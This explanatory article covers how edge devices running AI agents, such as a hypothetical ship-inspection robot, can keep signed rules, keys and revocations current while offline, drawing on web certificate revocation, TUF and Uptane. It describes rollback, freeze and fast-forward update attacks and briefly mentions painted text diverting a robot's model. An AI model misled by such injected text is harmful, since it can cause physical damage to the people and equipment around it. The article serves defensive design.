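# Keeping AI constraints current on edge devices that may never reconnect

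## What has to stay current on a device that may never reconnect?

An edge device is hardware that runs its software locally, away from a data centre, with or without a network link. Some of these devices now run AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions. *Agentic Edge AI*, an overview by Huq and Reyes from the security company Trend Micro, lists home robots, autonomous vehicles, wearables, security cameras, industrial instruments and defence equipment. In the design it describes, the device senses, reasons and acts on board, and the cloud is optional. The agent works under permissions, cryptographic keys and rules that its operator set before deployment. While the device is disconnected, the operator may withdraw a permission, lose control of a key, or discover that a rule was dangerous all along. The device can't receive a correction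 until its next connection, which may never come.

One example is an inspection robot that crawls through a cargo ship's holds and ballast tanks looking for corrosion and leaks. A language model running on the robot reads the gauges, plans the route and writes up the findings. The robot also carries a rule set, a signed and versioned file that lists what it may and may not do. For instance, it may open inspection hatches but not valves, and it must keep two metres away from the crew. The robot has a network link only in some ports, so for the weeks in between it works with whatever was on board when the ship sailed.

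The robot is hypothetical, but comparable systems are already running. *ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) describes an agent that ran aboard the International Space Station on a processor with no graphics chip. A language model of 1.54 billion parameters advised a separate controller, which tried to keep the processor busy but just below its temperature limit. The model sometimes took about ten minutes to answer, a long delay on a station that passes between sunlight and shadow every 45 minutes, and the system beat its baseline only after Mousist matched its timing to the orbit. The station has regular contact with the ground, so the experiment is better evidence that a model can run locally than that it can work in isolation. The model took its temperature limit and strategy from a fixed block of text, in effect a small rule set, so its advice depended on the limit in that text being correct.

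Robot makers are also running models on the device. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind model that turns images and instructions into movement. It runs on the robot itself because many robots have to work without network delay or an internet connection. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, lists the model as available only to trusted testers. EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board* covers a December 2026 result from Multiverse Computing, which shrank a robot model by about 60% and ran it on an onboard computer where the original had run out of memory.

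Not every robot will run its model onboard. Microsoft Research's *What if robots didn't need all their AI onboard?* (2026) reports that moving the model off the robot can improve task success and efficiency. Meyer and Larmanjat's *Disconnected but resilient* (2026), written for Google Cloud, recommends using a large cloud model while bandwidth allows and switching to a smaller local one as soon as the link fails, so that the agent keeps working in conditions where most systems would stop. An agent that loses contact under this setup keeps running on a weaker model, and nobody can correct it.

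### Signatures and certificates

A new rule set may reach the ship over a port's wireless network or on a memory stick. The robot should trust neither, so it checks the file's digital signature instead. The publisher of the rules holds a private key, which stays secret, and a mathematically linked public key, which anyone may have. The publisher's software signs a file by computing a hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) and transforming it with the private key. The robot computes the hash of the file it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. As CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, explains, any change to the message produces a different hash, so an altered file fails the check.

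According to the *digital signature* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a signature provides evidence of the data's origin and integrity and keeps the signer from disowning the data later. The entry does not mention whether the data are still current. A rule set that the publisher signed three years ago and withdrew last week still passes the signature check.

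The robot also needs some assurance that the public key belongs to the publisher, which certificates provide. Cooper et al. (2008), in *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile*, the internet's standard for certificates, define them as data structures that bind a public key to a subject, which may be a person or a system. Each one is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for this connection. To check the authority's signature, the robot needs the authority's public key, which may come in a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up a chain. The chain ends at a small number of keys that somebody installed on the device beforehand. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), from the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, calls this principle transitive trust: someone who relies fully on Bob's judgement can also rely on the people Bob vouches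 for. On the ship, the manufacturer installed a root key at the factory, the root key authorises a rules key, and the publisher signs each rule set with the rules key.

Much of this suits a device at sea. A machine can check a certificate's signature and dates by itself, so certificates can travel over untrusted connections and sit in unsecured storage, Cooper et al. write. The weak point is revocation, which means withdrawing a certificate, key or permission before its end date. An authority may need to revoke a certificate because a thief has stolen the private key or because it issued the certificate by mistake. Revocation doesn't alter the certificate. The authority adds the serial number to a separate signed list, and a device without the latest list can't tell that the certificate has been revoked. The standard also allows an end date that means "forever". APNIC calls using it "incredibly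 foolhardy", though it must tempt anyone who builds a machine that may never reconnect for a renewal.

### Four things that go out of date

The robot's credentials are the certificate and private key it uses to identify itself to other machines, such as the controller that unlocks the hatches. If someone copies the private key, the operator has to revoke the certificate, and the revocation has to reach the hatch controller, because the controller checks the certificate before unlocking a hatch. On a ship the controller is probably offline too, so revocation can fail even when the robot is ashore and online.

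The public keys that the robot uses to check signatures can also go stale. Suppose a thief obtains the private rules key. The publisher then generates a new pair and replaces the old public key on every robot it can reach, which is called key rotation. A robot that was at sea during the change will accept forged rules that the thief signs with the old key and reject genuine rules signed with the new one. Cooper et al. hold that all key pairs need regular replacement, even without a theft. They add that off-line methods exist for this and every other management task, some of which involve delivering a physical token.

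The rule set goes out of date for more ordinary reasons. Suppose version 12 lets the robot enter a tank when its sensor shows flammable gas below a tenth of the explosive concentration. An accident on another ship then reveals that the sensor reads low in the cold, and the publisher issues version 13 with a stricter limit. A robot still running version 12 may drive an electric motor into an explosive atmosphere, even though nobody has stolen anything and every signature is valid.

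Finally, the model itself may prove unsafe. Testers might find that it misreads a common type of pressure gauge, or that words painted on a bulkhead can divert it from its task. Meyer and Larmanjat use the term "prompt-to-physical exploit" for attacks in which malicious input leads to physical damage. A new rule may not fix such a fault, and the operator may want an emergency recall to stop every affected robot.

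Rules are also much smaller than models. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) put a bundle of prompts or policies at kilobytes and a full set of model weights at gigabytes, and they note that people can audit the policies but not the weights. It therefore makes sense to send the two parts of a recall separately: the order to stop, which fits through almost any link, and the replacement model, which may have to wait for a port with a good connection.

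The other tasks depend on key rotation, because the robot should accept a new rule set, revocation list or stop order only if the signature matches a key it already holds. A robot that missed the key change will refuse all three.

### Five connectivity regimes

"Offline" covers very different situations, which Feretzakis and Papaspyridis divide into five regimes, C0 to C4. They present the scheme as their own proposal, not an established standard.

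| Regime | Network | Where the model runs | How updates arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Persistent broadband link to the cloud | In the cloud, or partly on the device | Continuously, from the provider |
| C1, edge-assisted | Cloud within reach, but delay or privacy favours local computing | On the device, with the cloud as fallback | Through frequent synchronisation |
| C2, offline-capable | Works offline and connects periodically | On the device | In scheduled windows |
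| C3, disconnected with controlled updates | No routine two-way link | On the device | As signed files on controlled channels or media, including one-way links |
| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection to outside networks | On the device, with everything installed beforehand | By hand, with checks before activation |

The regimes describe deployments and are not a strict scale of connectivity. A C0 and a C1 device may have the same link and differ only in where the model runs. The robots that interest Microsoft Research belong in these two regimes because their performance depends on a remote computer.

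The ship's robot is in C2 as long as the ship reaches ports with a link on a schedule and someone ashore plans for them. If the owner moves the ship to a route where no port has a usable link, and the chief engineer starts collecting updates on a memory stick, the robot is in C3. According to Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, the main risks change with the regime, from data theft over the network at C0 and C1 to the update supply chain, removable media, insiders and covert channels at C3 and C4.

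Even at C4, the most isolated regime in the scheme, somebody still carries updates to the device. But if the ship goes to a new owner who has no dealings with the publisher, the robot may keep working for years with no update channel, and the scheme doesn't cover that case.

### The silence problem

Suppose the robot has received nothing for 40 days. The publisher may have issued nothing, or it may have issued a stop order on the second day that is still waiting on a server in the next port. The robot's memory is the same in both cases, so no program on board, not even a more capable model, can tell which is true. A revocation list has the same limitation on a smaller scale. APNIC points out that if a certificate is missing from the list, we can conclude only that the authority had not revoked it when it made the list.

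An attacker can exploit a device's time offline by giving it an outdated update. The IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, describes this attack in its model for updating firmware, a device's built-in software. If the robot runs version 12 and the publisher has reached version 19, an attacker who knows of a security flaw in version 15 can deliver that version with its genuine signature. Version 15 is newer than the installed version, so it passes a check that blocks downgrades, and the robot, having been offline, treats it as the latest.

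The IETF's remedies depend on who the attacker is. If the attacker is on the network, the device can display the update's expiry date and ask its user to confirm. If the user is the attacker, the IETF suggests an online confirmation, for example from a trusted time server, but that requires a connection the robot lacks. Numbering the versions is of limited help because, as Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note, sequence numbers cannot reveal that someone is withholding newer versions. In their tests on a Raspberry Pi computer, signature and hash checks alone accepted six of nine update attacks.

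If the publisher had committed in advance to sending a signed message every seven days, an eighth day without one would indicate that something had failed or was blocking the messages. It would not show whether the rules had changed, and the robot would need a clock that an attacker could not set back.

The operator ashore has a similar problem, because without a reply it does not know whether the robot received the order. Meyer and Larmanjat write of revoking a misbehaving agent's credentials "instantly" and also ask for the ability to patch or halt rogue agents in disconnected environments, but they do not explain how. A revocation takes effect immediately only on machines that receive it immediately. Other machines have an exposure window, which is the time between the decision to withdraw something and the moment the device can no longer use it.

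For a robot that reconnects late, the window eventually closes, and its average length depends on the pattern of port calls. Let *L* be the gap between two links. If the operator's decision is equally likely to fall on any day, the average wait for the next link is the mean of *L*² divided by twice the mean of *L*. With a link every 30 days, the average wait is 15 days. With gaps that alternate between 10 and 50 days, which also average 30, it is almost 22 days, because a decision is more likely to fall in a long gap. When gaps vary, an operator who plans from the average interval between port calls will therefore underestimate the exposure. The longest possible wait is the length of the longest gap.

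A hand-carried memory stick with last month's rules passes the signature check as easily as one with today's, so the robot's protection depends partly on the care and honesty of whoever carries the stick. A one-way satellite broadcast may arrive within seconds, but the robot can't confirm that it received the update. The publisher can't tell whether a robot installed the update or missed it because it was inside a steel tank, and can do little except repeat the broadcast.

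Some robots never reconnect, because the ship changed hands, the publisher went out of business, or the radio failed and no one repaired it. No signed message can reach them, so the only limits that still apply are those already on board at the last contact. A permission ends only if it has a built-in expiry, as a lease does. A lease lapses at a set time or after a set number of actions unless someone renews it. Without a built-in expiry, the exposure window stays open for as long as the hardware works.

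## What did the web learn from revoking certificates?

A web browser has the same problem as the controller on the ship's hatches. Even when a website's certificate has a valid signature and hasn't expired, the browser has to find out whether the authority has since revoked it. This should be easier for the browser, which is nearly always online when it needs to check. Even so, engineers spent more than a decade trying to make revocation work, and the bodies that set the web's rules now increasingly rely on certificates that expire within weeks or days.

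### Lists, live queries and stapling

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a list of revoked serial numbers signed by the certificate authority. Each certificate contains the address of its list. The browser downloads the list, checks the authority's signature and looks for the certificate's serial number. Each list has an expiry date, so the browser can keep a copy until then. Most expire within a day, but Entrust (2023), a certificate authority at the time, warned that a list may be valid for up to ten days. An attacker can therefore keep presenting an old list for days after a revocation.

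Revocation lists can also be large. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that half of all lists were under 900 bytes, but these small lists covered few certificates. The list for the median certificate was 51 kB, and the largest, from Apple, was 76 MB. To check one certificate, a browser had to download the whole list before it could finish opening the connection.

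The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets the browser check a single certificate instead. The authority's server returns a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", usually smaller than 1 kB and valid for a few days. Unless the browser has a stored reply, it and the authority's server must both be online when the user connects, and the user has to wait. *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012) put the median wait at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second.

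The queries also show the authority which websites a person visits. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, handled about 340 billion queries a month at its peak in 2025 (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). It chose not to keep the browsing information, but Aas points out that the law could compel an authority to collect it.

With stapling, the website's server fetches the signed reply and sends it along with the certificate. The browser doesn't have to contact the authority, though the server must do so every few days. Stapling would suit the ship well because the robot could collect a signed reply about its own certificate in port and show it to the hatch controller, which would never need a network link. But a thief with the robot's private key could do the same. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) describes how an attacker can save a "good"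 reply from before the revocation and staple it until it expires.

Few websites adopted stapling. In a March 2015 scan, Liu and colleagues found that only 2.6% of servers with valid certificates supported it, and correcting for servers that staple only some of the time raises the figure only slightly.

### Lists sent in advance

Google's Chrome regularly downloads a short list of revoked certificates, called a CRLSet, through its update system, and generally makes no live queries about a certificate's status. The Chromium Projects' *CRLSets* describes the lists mainly as a way to block certificates in an emergency.

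An attacker can block these updates too, but has to keep blocking them from the moment of revocation, whereas a live query only has to be blocked during the attack itself. According to ImperialViolet, the longer block is much harder. That is true when the target is someone with a laptop in a café, but a robot at sea is cut off from updates for the whole voyage, even without an attacker.

Google's CRLSets add revocations quickly but omit most of them. Liu and colleagues found only 0.35% of 11.5 million revocations in CRLSets. Of those included, 60% appeared within a day and more than 90% within two. By 2025, a CRLSet held about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1%, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025).

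Mozilla uses CRLite to send Firefox the whole set of revocations. CRLite relies on Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of issued certificates. Because Mozilla can read nearly all live certificates from these logs, it can build a compact test for revocation and check in advance that the test gives the right answer for each of them. An early version was too big to turn on for everyone. By mid-2024, users who had enabled it were downloading about 26 MB every ten days. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) presents the data structure that solved this problem.

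On 31 October 2024, Mozilla's system counted *n* = 903 million live certificates, of which authorities had revoked *r* = 8.7 million. If the revocations were spread at random, no encoding could average much less than *n* × *H*(*r*/*n*) bits, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). With these numbers the limit is about 8.8 MB. The clubcard took 7.0 MB. It could be smaller because some authorities revoke far more often than others, and Schanck uses this by grouping the certificates by issuer and encoding each group separately.

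The encoding has two levels. The first is a filter that matches every revoked certificate and, by chance, a small share of the good ones. If a single filter covered the whole web and wrongly matched one good certificate in 64, it would match about 14 million good certificates. Mozilla has the full list and can identify these errors, so the second level stores roughly one bit per match to separate the good certificates from the revoked ones.

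Firefox now downloads about 300 kB of revocation data a day, through a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and small updates every 12 hours. The raw lists from all authorities add up to 300 MB. Schanck estimates that updating every 48 hours instead of every 6, with fewer snapshots as well, cuts the daily download by only about 70%, from 493 kB to 150 kB.

| Method | Who must be online | How old the answer may be | If no answer comes |
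|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | Browser and authority, whenever the stored list expires | Usually up to a day, at most about ten days | Most browsers accept the certificate |
| OCSP | Browser and authority, at the moment of connection unless a reply is stored | A few days | Most browsers accept the certificate |
| Stapling | Website's server and authority, every few days | A few days | The browser tries another check or accepts the certificate |
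| CRLSets | Browser and Google's update service, about daily | Usually one or two days, longer if updates stop | Chrome goes on using the old list |
| CRLite | Browser and Mozilla's update service, every 12 hours | About 12 hours plus the authority's own delay, longer if updates stop | Firefox uses the old data and tries other checks for certificates it doesn't cover |

### Why browsers fail open

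When a browser can't find out whether a certificate has been revoked, it can either refuse the certificate (failing closed, or hard-fail) or accept it (failing open, or soft-fail). ImperialViolet explains why nearly everyone chose to fail open. Status servers are sometimes unreachable even when nobody is attacking them. For example, a hotel's wireless network may ask guests to log in on an encrypted page while blocking every other address, including the server that could confirm the page's certificate. And if all browsers failed closed, anyone who knocked a status server offline would also block access to the websites that depended on it. Attackers would soon target those servers, and the certificate authorities would have to pay to defend them.

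To use a stolen website key against somebody, an attacker has to intercept that person's traffic, for example with a fake wireless access point. The attacker can then usually block the status query too, so the browser waits, gives up and accepts the revoked certificate. ImperialViolet compares the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" because it works nearly all the time, but not during an attack.

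Some attackers can redirect a website's traffic without controlling the user's connection. They can staple an old reply, so they don't need to block the revocation query. They can also get a new certificate from another authority, since authorities check only that the applicant controls the site.

ImperialViolet (2014) reports a counterargument from the security website GRC that a user who downloads a revocation list on a safe network is still protected when an attacker turns up later. The robot's situation is similar, as it would leave port with the latest list on board. That list would help only against keys that the authority had revoked before the ship sailed. On the web, even this protection would usually last less than a day before the list expired.

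ImperialViolet itself makes an exception for signed software. Someone who emails a victim a doctored program usually can't block the victim's status queries, so a check that fails open still makes the attack much harder. The same reasoning applies to a rule set on a memory stick if the robot checks it in port, because whoever tampered with the stick may not control the port's network. At sea the query always fails, so the check adds no protection.

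Liu and colleagues argue for failing closed because it would warn users of a real risk, and users' complaints would put pressure on authorities with unreliable servers. They say authorities can make the status servers harder to attack by distributing copies of the replies through large delivery networks. Let's Encrypt's experience partly supports them. Its delivery network handled more than 140,000 queries a second, and only 15,000 a second reached Let's Encrypt's own servers. But Akamai had donated that network for ten years, and Aas writes that running the service still took considerable resources.

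Website owners could choose to fail closed by including a marker called Must-Staple in their certificates, which instructed browsers to require a stapled reply. The idea never became popular, Helme writes, because owners didn't want their site's availability to depend on a status server they didn't control. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* announced that all requests for the marker would fail from 7 May 2025.

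### Heartbleed and after

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that could expose a server's private key. Owners of affected websites needed new keys and had to get their old certificates revoked at about the same time, which made the lists of revoked certificates longer. Schanck cites an estimate by Cloudflare, which runs a large content delivery network, that sending out the longer lists added $400,000 to one certificate authority's monthly bandwidth bill.

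Liu and colleagues studied this period using 74 scans, made between October 2013 and March 2015, of the entire IPv4 address space, the internet's older addressing system. They found 38.5 million different certificates, of which 5.07 million were valid at some point. From October 2014 they also downloaded 2,800 revocation lists every day.

Before Heartbleed, authorities had revoked just over 1% of unexpired certificates. By March 2015 they had revoked more than 8%, mostly because of the flaw. This was still far too low. An earlier study, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked their certificates had done so a month after the disclosure. Others had revoked a certificate but kept using it on some of their machines. Another 4,384 certificates contained no address for a revocation list or a status query, so nobody could revoke them effectively.

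The researchers then tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system with 244 certificate set-ups. No browser did everything right. With few exceptions, only Internet Explorer 11 refused a website's certificate outright when its status was unavailable. None of the mobile browsers they tested checked for revocation at all, which the researchers attribute to a wish to save bandwidth. So the devices with the weakest connections had the least protection, which is a bad precedent for robots. Liu and colleagues also describe a stalemate in which site owners rarely requested revocations because browsers didn't check for them, which in turn gave browser makers little reason to start checking.

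In the newest coverage figures, Schanck found that CRLite handled about 93% of the checks in Firefox Nightly, the browser's test version. Another 5% involved certificates that the data didn't cover, probably because they were very new or came from private authorities, and 2% came from users who hadn't downloaded any data. If Firefox had refused every certificate that CRLite couldn't settle, about one check in fourteen would have failed. Complete lists make failing closed much less disruptive than it was in 2014, but it would still break a lot of connections.

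Even a complete copy of an authority's revocation list lacks any revocations the authority failed to include. Let's Encrypt's *2026.06.03 CRLs Temporarily Missing Revoked Serials* (2026) reports that a database fault temporarily left recent revocations out of the authority's published lists. The lists were signed and up to date, and a browser relying on them would have accepted the revoked certificates they omitted.

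### Shorter lifetimes

An expiry date needs much less cooperation than revocation. The authority writes it into the certificate at the start, and every browser checks it without contacting anyone. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, used this argument when it voted to shorten certificate lifetimes. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) says that status services do not protect users adequately and that revocation does not consistently happen on time even when the rules require it, but it calls validity periods "incredibly reliable". Twenty-five authorities voted in favour and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes.

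The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* cut the maximum lifetime of a web certificate from 398 days to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and will cut it to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029. In a July 2026 ballot, the CA/Browser Forum (2026) proposed removing an outdated 398-day limit from its separate guidelines for extended validation certificates, which require stricter identity checks. The shorter limits already applied to these certificates.

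Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocations only as lists. Google's certificate authority, Google Trust Services, planned the same step but postponed it to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time (*October 2025*, 2025). In January 2026, Let's Encrypt made certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week, available to everyone. One reason, according to McPherrin (2026) in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, is that revocation is unreliable, so with a 90-day certificate many users remain vulnerable to a stolen key for up to 90 days.

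The six-day certificates are optional, and most website owners haven't chosen them. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, last updated in July 2026, says the vast majority of its certificates last 90 days. Let's Encrypt will reduce the default to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in February 2028, according to its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*.

Shorter certificate lifetimes leave less time to renew when the authority is unavailable. Let's Encrypt suggests renewing a certificate about two thirds of the way through its life, which leaves the last third as a reserve in case something goes wrong. That reserve is 30 days for a 90-day certificate, 15 days for a 45-day one, and about 53 hours for a 160-hour one. Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) describes a real interruption, in which the authority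 temporarily stopped issuing certificates after finding that some of its intermediate certificates broke the rules.

### The same method on a ship

A two-day reserve is enough for web servers because software renews their certificates and can retry every few hours. Let's Encrypt says it originally chose a 90-day certificate lifetime because renewal by hand was still possible, and that it became comfortable with shorter lifetimes as automation spread. It now advises against renewing by hand. The robot's software could request a renewal, but it cannot reach the authority for most of the voyage.

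Suppose a ship alternates between 10 and 50 days at sea, and its robot gets a new certificate in each port. A 47-day certificate would run out three days before the end of the long leg. A 160-hour certificate would run out in the first week, and for the remaining 43 days the hatch controller would have to refuse the robot or ignore the expiry date. To last the long leg, the certificate must be valid for 50 days plus a reserve for bad weather or a port where the link is down. With a reserve of 25 days, a thief who copied the key on the day of issue could use it for 75 days. Better automation can keep shortening this period on the web, but on the ship it can't fall below the longest gap between links.

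Setting the lifetime too short may also lead people to abandon the protection. The Taiwanese authority TWCA, one of the five that abstained in the Forum's vote, feared that websites unable to automate renewal might give up encryption altogether. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* relates this to browser design, since browsers warn about an unencrypted site fairly discreetly but make an expired certificate harder to miss. A crew that keeps finding the hatches locked because of an expired certificate may likewise switch the check off, and then a stolen key works indefinitely.

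The manufacturer can choose a longer certificate lifetime, because the Forum's limits apply only to certificates for servers reachable over the internet, not to those a private authority issues for a company's own robots. The manufacturer probably couldn't use CRLite, which depends on public logs, so it would have to publish its own revocation list. Entries in Liu and colleagues' sample averaged 38 bytes, so a list of 100 revoked robots would take up about 4 kB, small enough to fit on any memory stick or send over a very slow satellite link.

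Much of the web's effort went into compressing lists of millions of certificates, and a robot fleet can skip nearly all of that work. Delivering the lists is harder. Browsers get their lists, and any changes to their root certificates, through frequent updates, but a robot that misses its updates may be left with an old list and, eventually, expired root certificates.

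## How can a device tell that its rules are old?

The signature on a rule set shows the ship's robot who published it, but an outdated rule set also passes the signature check. A date inside the file helps only a little, because it shows when the publisher signed the rules but not whether they have changed since.

To judge a rule set's age, a device has to check it against either its memory of the versions it has already installed or a clock. The memory keeps it from going back to older rules, and the clock limits how long someone can pass off old rules as the latest ones.

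### Rollback and freeze attacks

In a rollback attack, someone gets a device to install an older version than the one it already has. Suppose the ship's robot runs version 13 of its rules, which corrected the limit for flammable gas. An attacker who kept a copy of version 12 brings it aboard on a memory stick, and the robot goes back to the dangerous limit. The attacker doesn't have to forge anything, because the publisher signed version 12.

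In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps newer versions from reaching the device. The publisher has released version 19, but whenever the robot asks for updates, the attacker replies with the genuine files for version 13. The Uptane standard, which covers software updates for road vehicles, distinguishes this from blocking the connection. A robot that gets no reply can at least record a failed request, but during a freeze it gets a correctly signed reply and has no reason to raise an alarm.

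An attacker can also combine genuine files that the publisher never released together, such as the newest rules and an old sensor calibration. The Update Framework's *Security* calls this a mix-and-match attack. According to *Empowering IoT Firmware Secure Update with Customization Rights* (2025), update systems such as UpKit let developers replace individual software modules but don't link the checks on one module to those on the next, which leaves room for rollback and similar attacks.

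### Counters that only go up

The simplest defence against a rollback is to number the versions. The robot stores the highest number it has accepted and refuses anything lower. This needs no clock or network, so it works as well in a ballast tank as in port. But the number must be stored where an attacker can't reset it. If a factory reset put it back to zero, the robot would accept every old version again.

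Uptane describes software in signed files called metadata, each of which has a version number. Each image, meaning the complete software for one unit, can also have a release counter. An attacker who takes over the server that issues installation instructions can sign a new instruction with a higher version number that points to an old image, but the unit will still refuse it because the image's release counter is too low.

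If version 14 makes the robot stop at every hatch, the publisher may want to go back to version 13. To do that, it has to sign the old contents under a new, higher number. Uptane's deployment guidance mentions an easier method, never raising the release counter, but advises against it because an attacker who controlled the instruction server could then install obsolete software.

A thief with a signing key can also use the counter to block the publisher's updates. In what The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack, the thief signs a file with an enormous version number, and the device then refuses genuine updates because their lower numbers make them look older. If the thief picks the highest number the format allows, the publisher can never exceed it. In Uptane, the device recovers by deleting the affected files, along with their version numbers, once the publisher has replaced the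 stolen keys.

A counter can't reveal a freeze, however. If someone withholds versions 14 to 19, 13 is still the highest number the robot has seen.

### Expiry dates and separate keys

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for securing software updates, and Uptane adapts it for vehicles. Under TUF, trust should expire if nobody renews it. The publisher signs a small file that identifies the current version and expires after, say, a day, and replaces it before then. An attacker can replay the old file only until it expires. Once it does, the device still won't have the newer rules, but it can tell that it may be missing updates.

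Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from a project that provides signing tools for open-source software, calls these regular signatures heartbeats and describes them as "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because they address a fairly narrow threat. The objection is reasonable for a laptop with a dependable connection. But the ship's robot goes weeks without updates even when nobody is attacking it, and of the defences so far, only an expiry date would let it detect that updates have stopped.

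To sign a new file every day, the publisher has to keep a key on a connected server, where a thief can reach it more easily. If the same key also approved new rules, a thief who stole it could write rules for the whole fleet. TUF therefore divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys. The numbers in the table are Uptane's examples for its main software store.

| Role | What it signs | Keys needed to sign | Where the keys are |
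|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of public keys for all four roles | 5 of 8 | Offline |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each file that devices may install | 3 of 4 | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current targets files | 1 of 2 | Usually online |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the latest snapshot | 1 of 2 | Usually online |

The robot's targets file would list version 19 of the rules and its hash. The snapshot prevents anyone from pairing a new targets file with an old one, and the timestamp shows which snapshot is the latest. A thief with only the timestamp key can keep presenting an old snapshot as the latest until the snapshot or the targets file expires. To issue new rules, the thief would also need three of the four targets keys, which the publisher keeps offline.

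Uptane suggests that the root file can last about a year, while the files that show whether updates are available should expire quickly, for example in a day. Commercial defaults can be longer. HERE Technologies' *Manage metadata expiry dates*, written for customers of its vehicle update service, gives 31 days for the targets file and 365 for the root file. If a customer forgets to renew these files, the service can't push updates.

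On a 50-day voyage, even a 31-day file expires before the ship reaches port. Under Uptane's guidance, a unit should still be able to start its installed software when the metadata has expired, because the expiry date only has to prevent it from accepting an outdated update. The robot would therefore keep running version 13. A manufacturer who wants it to stop, or to do less, has to build that in separately.

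### One Uptane update, step by step

*Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016) adapts TUF to cars because some of a car's many small computers, called electronic control units, are too slow to carry out every check. *zk-ScalHard* (2026) describes Uptane as the current industry standard for secure over-the-air vehicle updates.

Uptane uses two servers, called repositories. The Image repository holds the software. People run it, sign its targets files with offline keys and change its contents perhaps once or twice a month. The Director repository is an automated service that selects the software each vehicle should install and signs those instructions on demand with online keys. The car's main unit, called the Primary, accepts a software image only if the information about it in both repositories matches.

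Suppose a manufacturer has corrected a fault in a brake controller. The new image has release counter 8, and the old one has 7. The update then goes as follows:

1. Each unit signs a report with the hash of its installed software and the latest time it knows. The Primary bundles the reports and sends them to the Director.
2. The Director checks the signatures, looks up the car in its inventory and works out that the brake controller needs the new image. It signs new targets, snapshot and timestamp files for this car.
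3. The Primary gets the time from a secure source. It then downloads the Director's root file, applies any key changes and checks that the file hasn't expired.
4. The Primary downloads the timestamp file and checks its signature, its version number (against a rollback) and its expiry date (against a freeze). If the timestamp points to a snapshot that the Primary already has, there is nothing new and the process ends.
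5. Otherwise the Primary downloads the snapshot and compares its hash and version number with those in the timestamp. It checks that no targets file has dropped to a lower version or disappeared since the last snapshot. It then downloads the targets file, whose version must match the snapshot.
6. The Primary goes through the same series of files from the Image repository and compares the two descriptions of the brake software. The length and hashes must be identical, and the release counter must not be lower than the previous one. Manufacturers can also require the hardware type and release counter to match.
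7. The Primary downloads the image, checks its hash and passes it to the brake controller. The controller makes its own checks, installs the image at a safe moment, such as when the car is parked, and signs a new report.

An attacker who takes over the Director can sign instructions for any car. A forged brake image would still fail at step 6, because its hash wouldn't match the one that people at the manufacturer or its supplier had signed offline. But the attacker could instruct a car to install a combination of genuine images that don't work together.

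Weaker units may do what Uptane calls partial verification, checking only the Director's targets file. Anyone who steals the Director's targets key and can send messages inside the car can install malicious software on these units. They also have no fully secure way to replace a compromised key.

According to Kuppusamy and colleagues, an attacker must steal the Director, snapshot and timestamp keys to freeze the main unit, and the freeze lasts only until the earliest remaining expiry date. With the root keys, the freeze could last indefinitely. An attacker can block the car's connection without any keys, and Uptane doesn't claim to prevent that.

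*Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) cites Boureanu's symbolic proof of Uptane 2.0, which models the messages and cryptography mathematically. It also describes a testing project that simulated an attack in which malicious firmware compromised Uptane's repositories. A proof of the protocol doesn't cover mistakes in a manufacturer's own code. Uptane also doesn't guarantee protection against someone who controls both repositories, which its standard leaves out of the threat model.

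### Updates carried by hand

The walk-through needs a two-way link because the car sends a report and the Director prepares a reply for that car. The Uptane standard assumes that vehicles can reach its servers, though it notes that some stay offline for long periods and miss updates. If the ship's chief engineer copied a normal set of Director files onto a memory stick, the files might expire before the stick reached the robot.

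Uptane's specification for this case adds an "Offline-update" role to the Director. The role signs lists of images that devices may install together without a connection. Somebody copies the lists, the images and both repositories' current metadata onto a USB drive or a workshop tool.

At least one company, Toradex, which makes small industrial computers, sells a working system for offline updates. Its *Secure Offline Updates Overview* describes an update package called a Lockbox. A device starts the update when somebody inserts a USB stick or SD card, and one Lockbox can serve devices with different hardware. *Secure Offline Updates*, from Toradex's software platform Torizon, says the feature uses Uptane, as the platform's online updates do.

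If the stick takes three weeks to reach the ship, the expiry date on its files must be at least three weeks away. During that time, anyone with a copy of the files can present them to the robot as the latest release, even if the publisher issued a correction the day after signing them.

### The need for a secure clock

An expiry date works only if the device's clock is roughly right. Suppose a file is valid until 30 June and today is 10 June. If the device's clock has jumped ahead to August, the device rejects the file as expired and can't update. If the clock is stuck in May, an attacker can keep presenting the file long after June, and the device will treat it as current.

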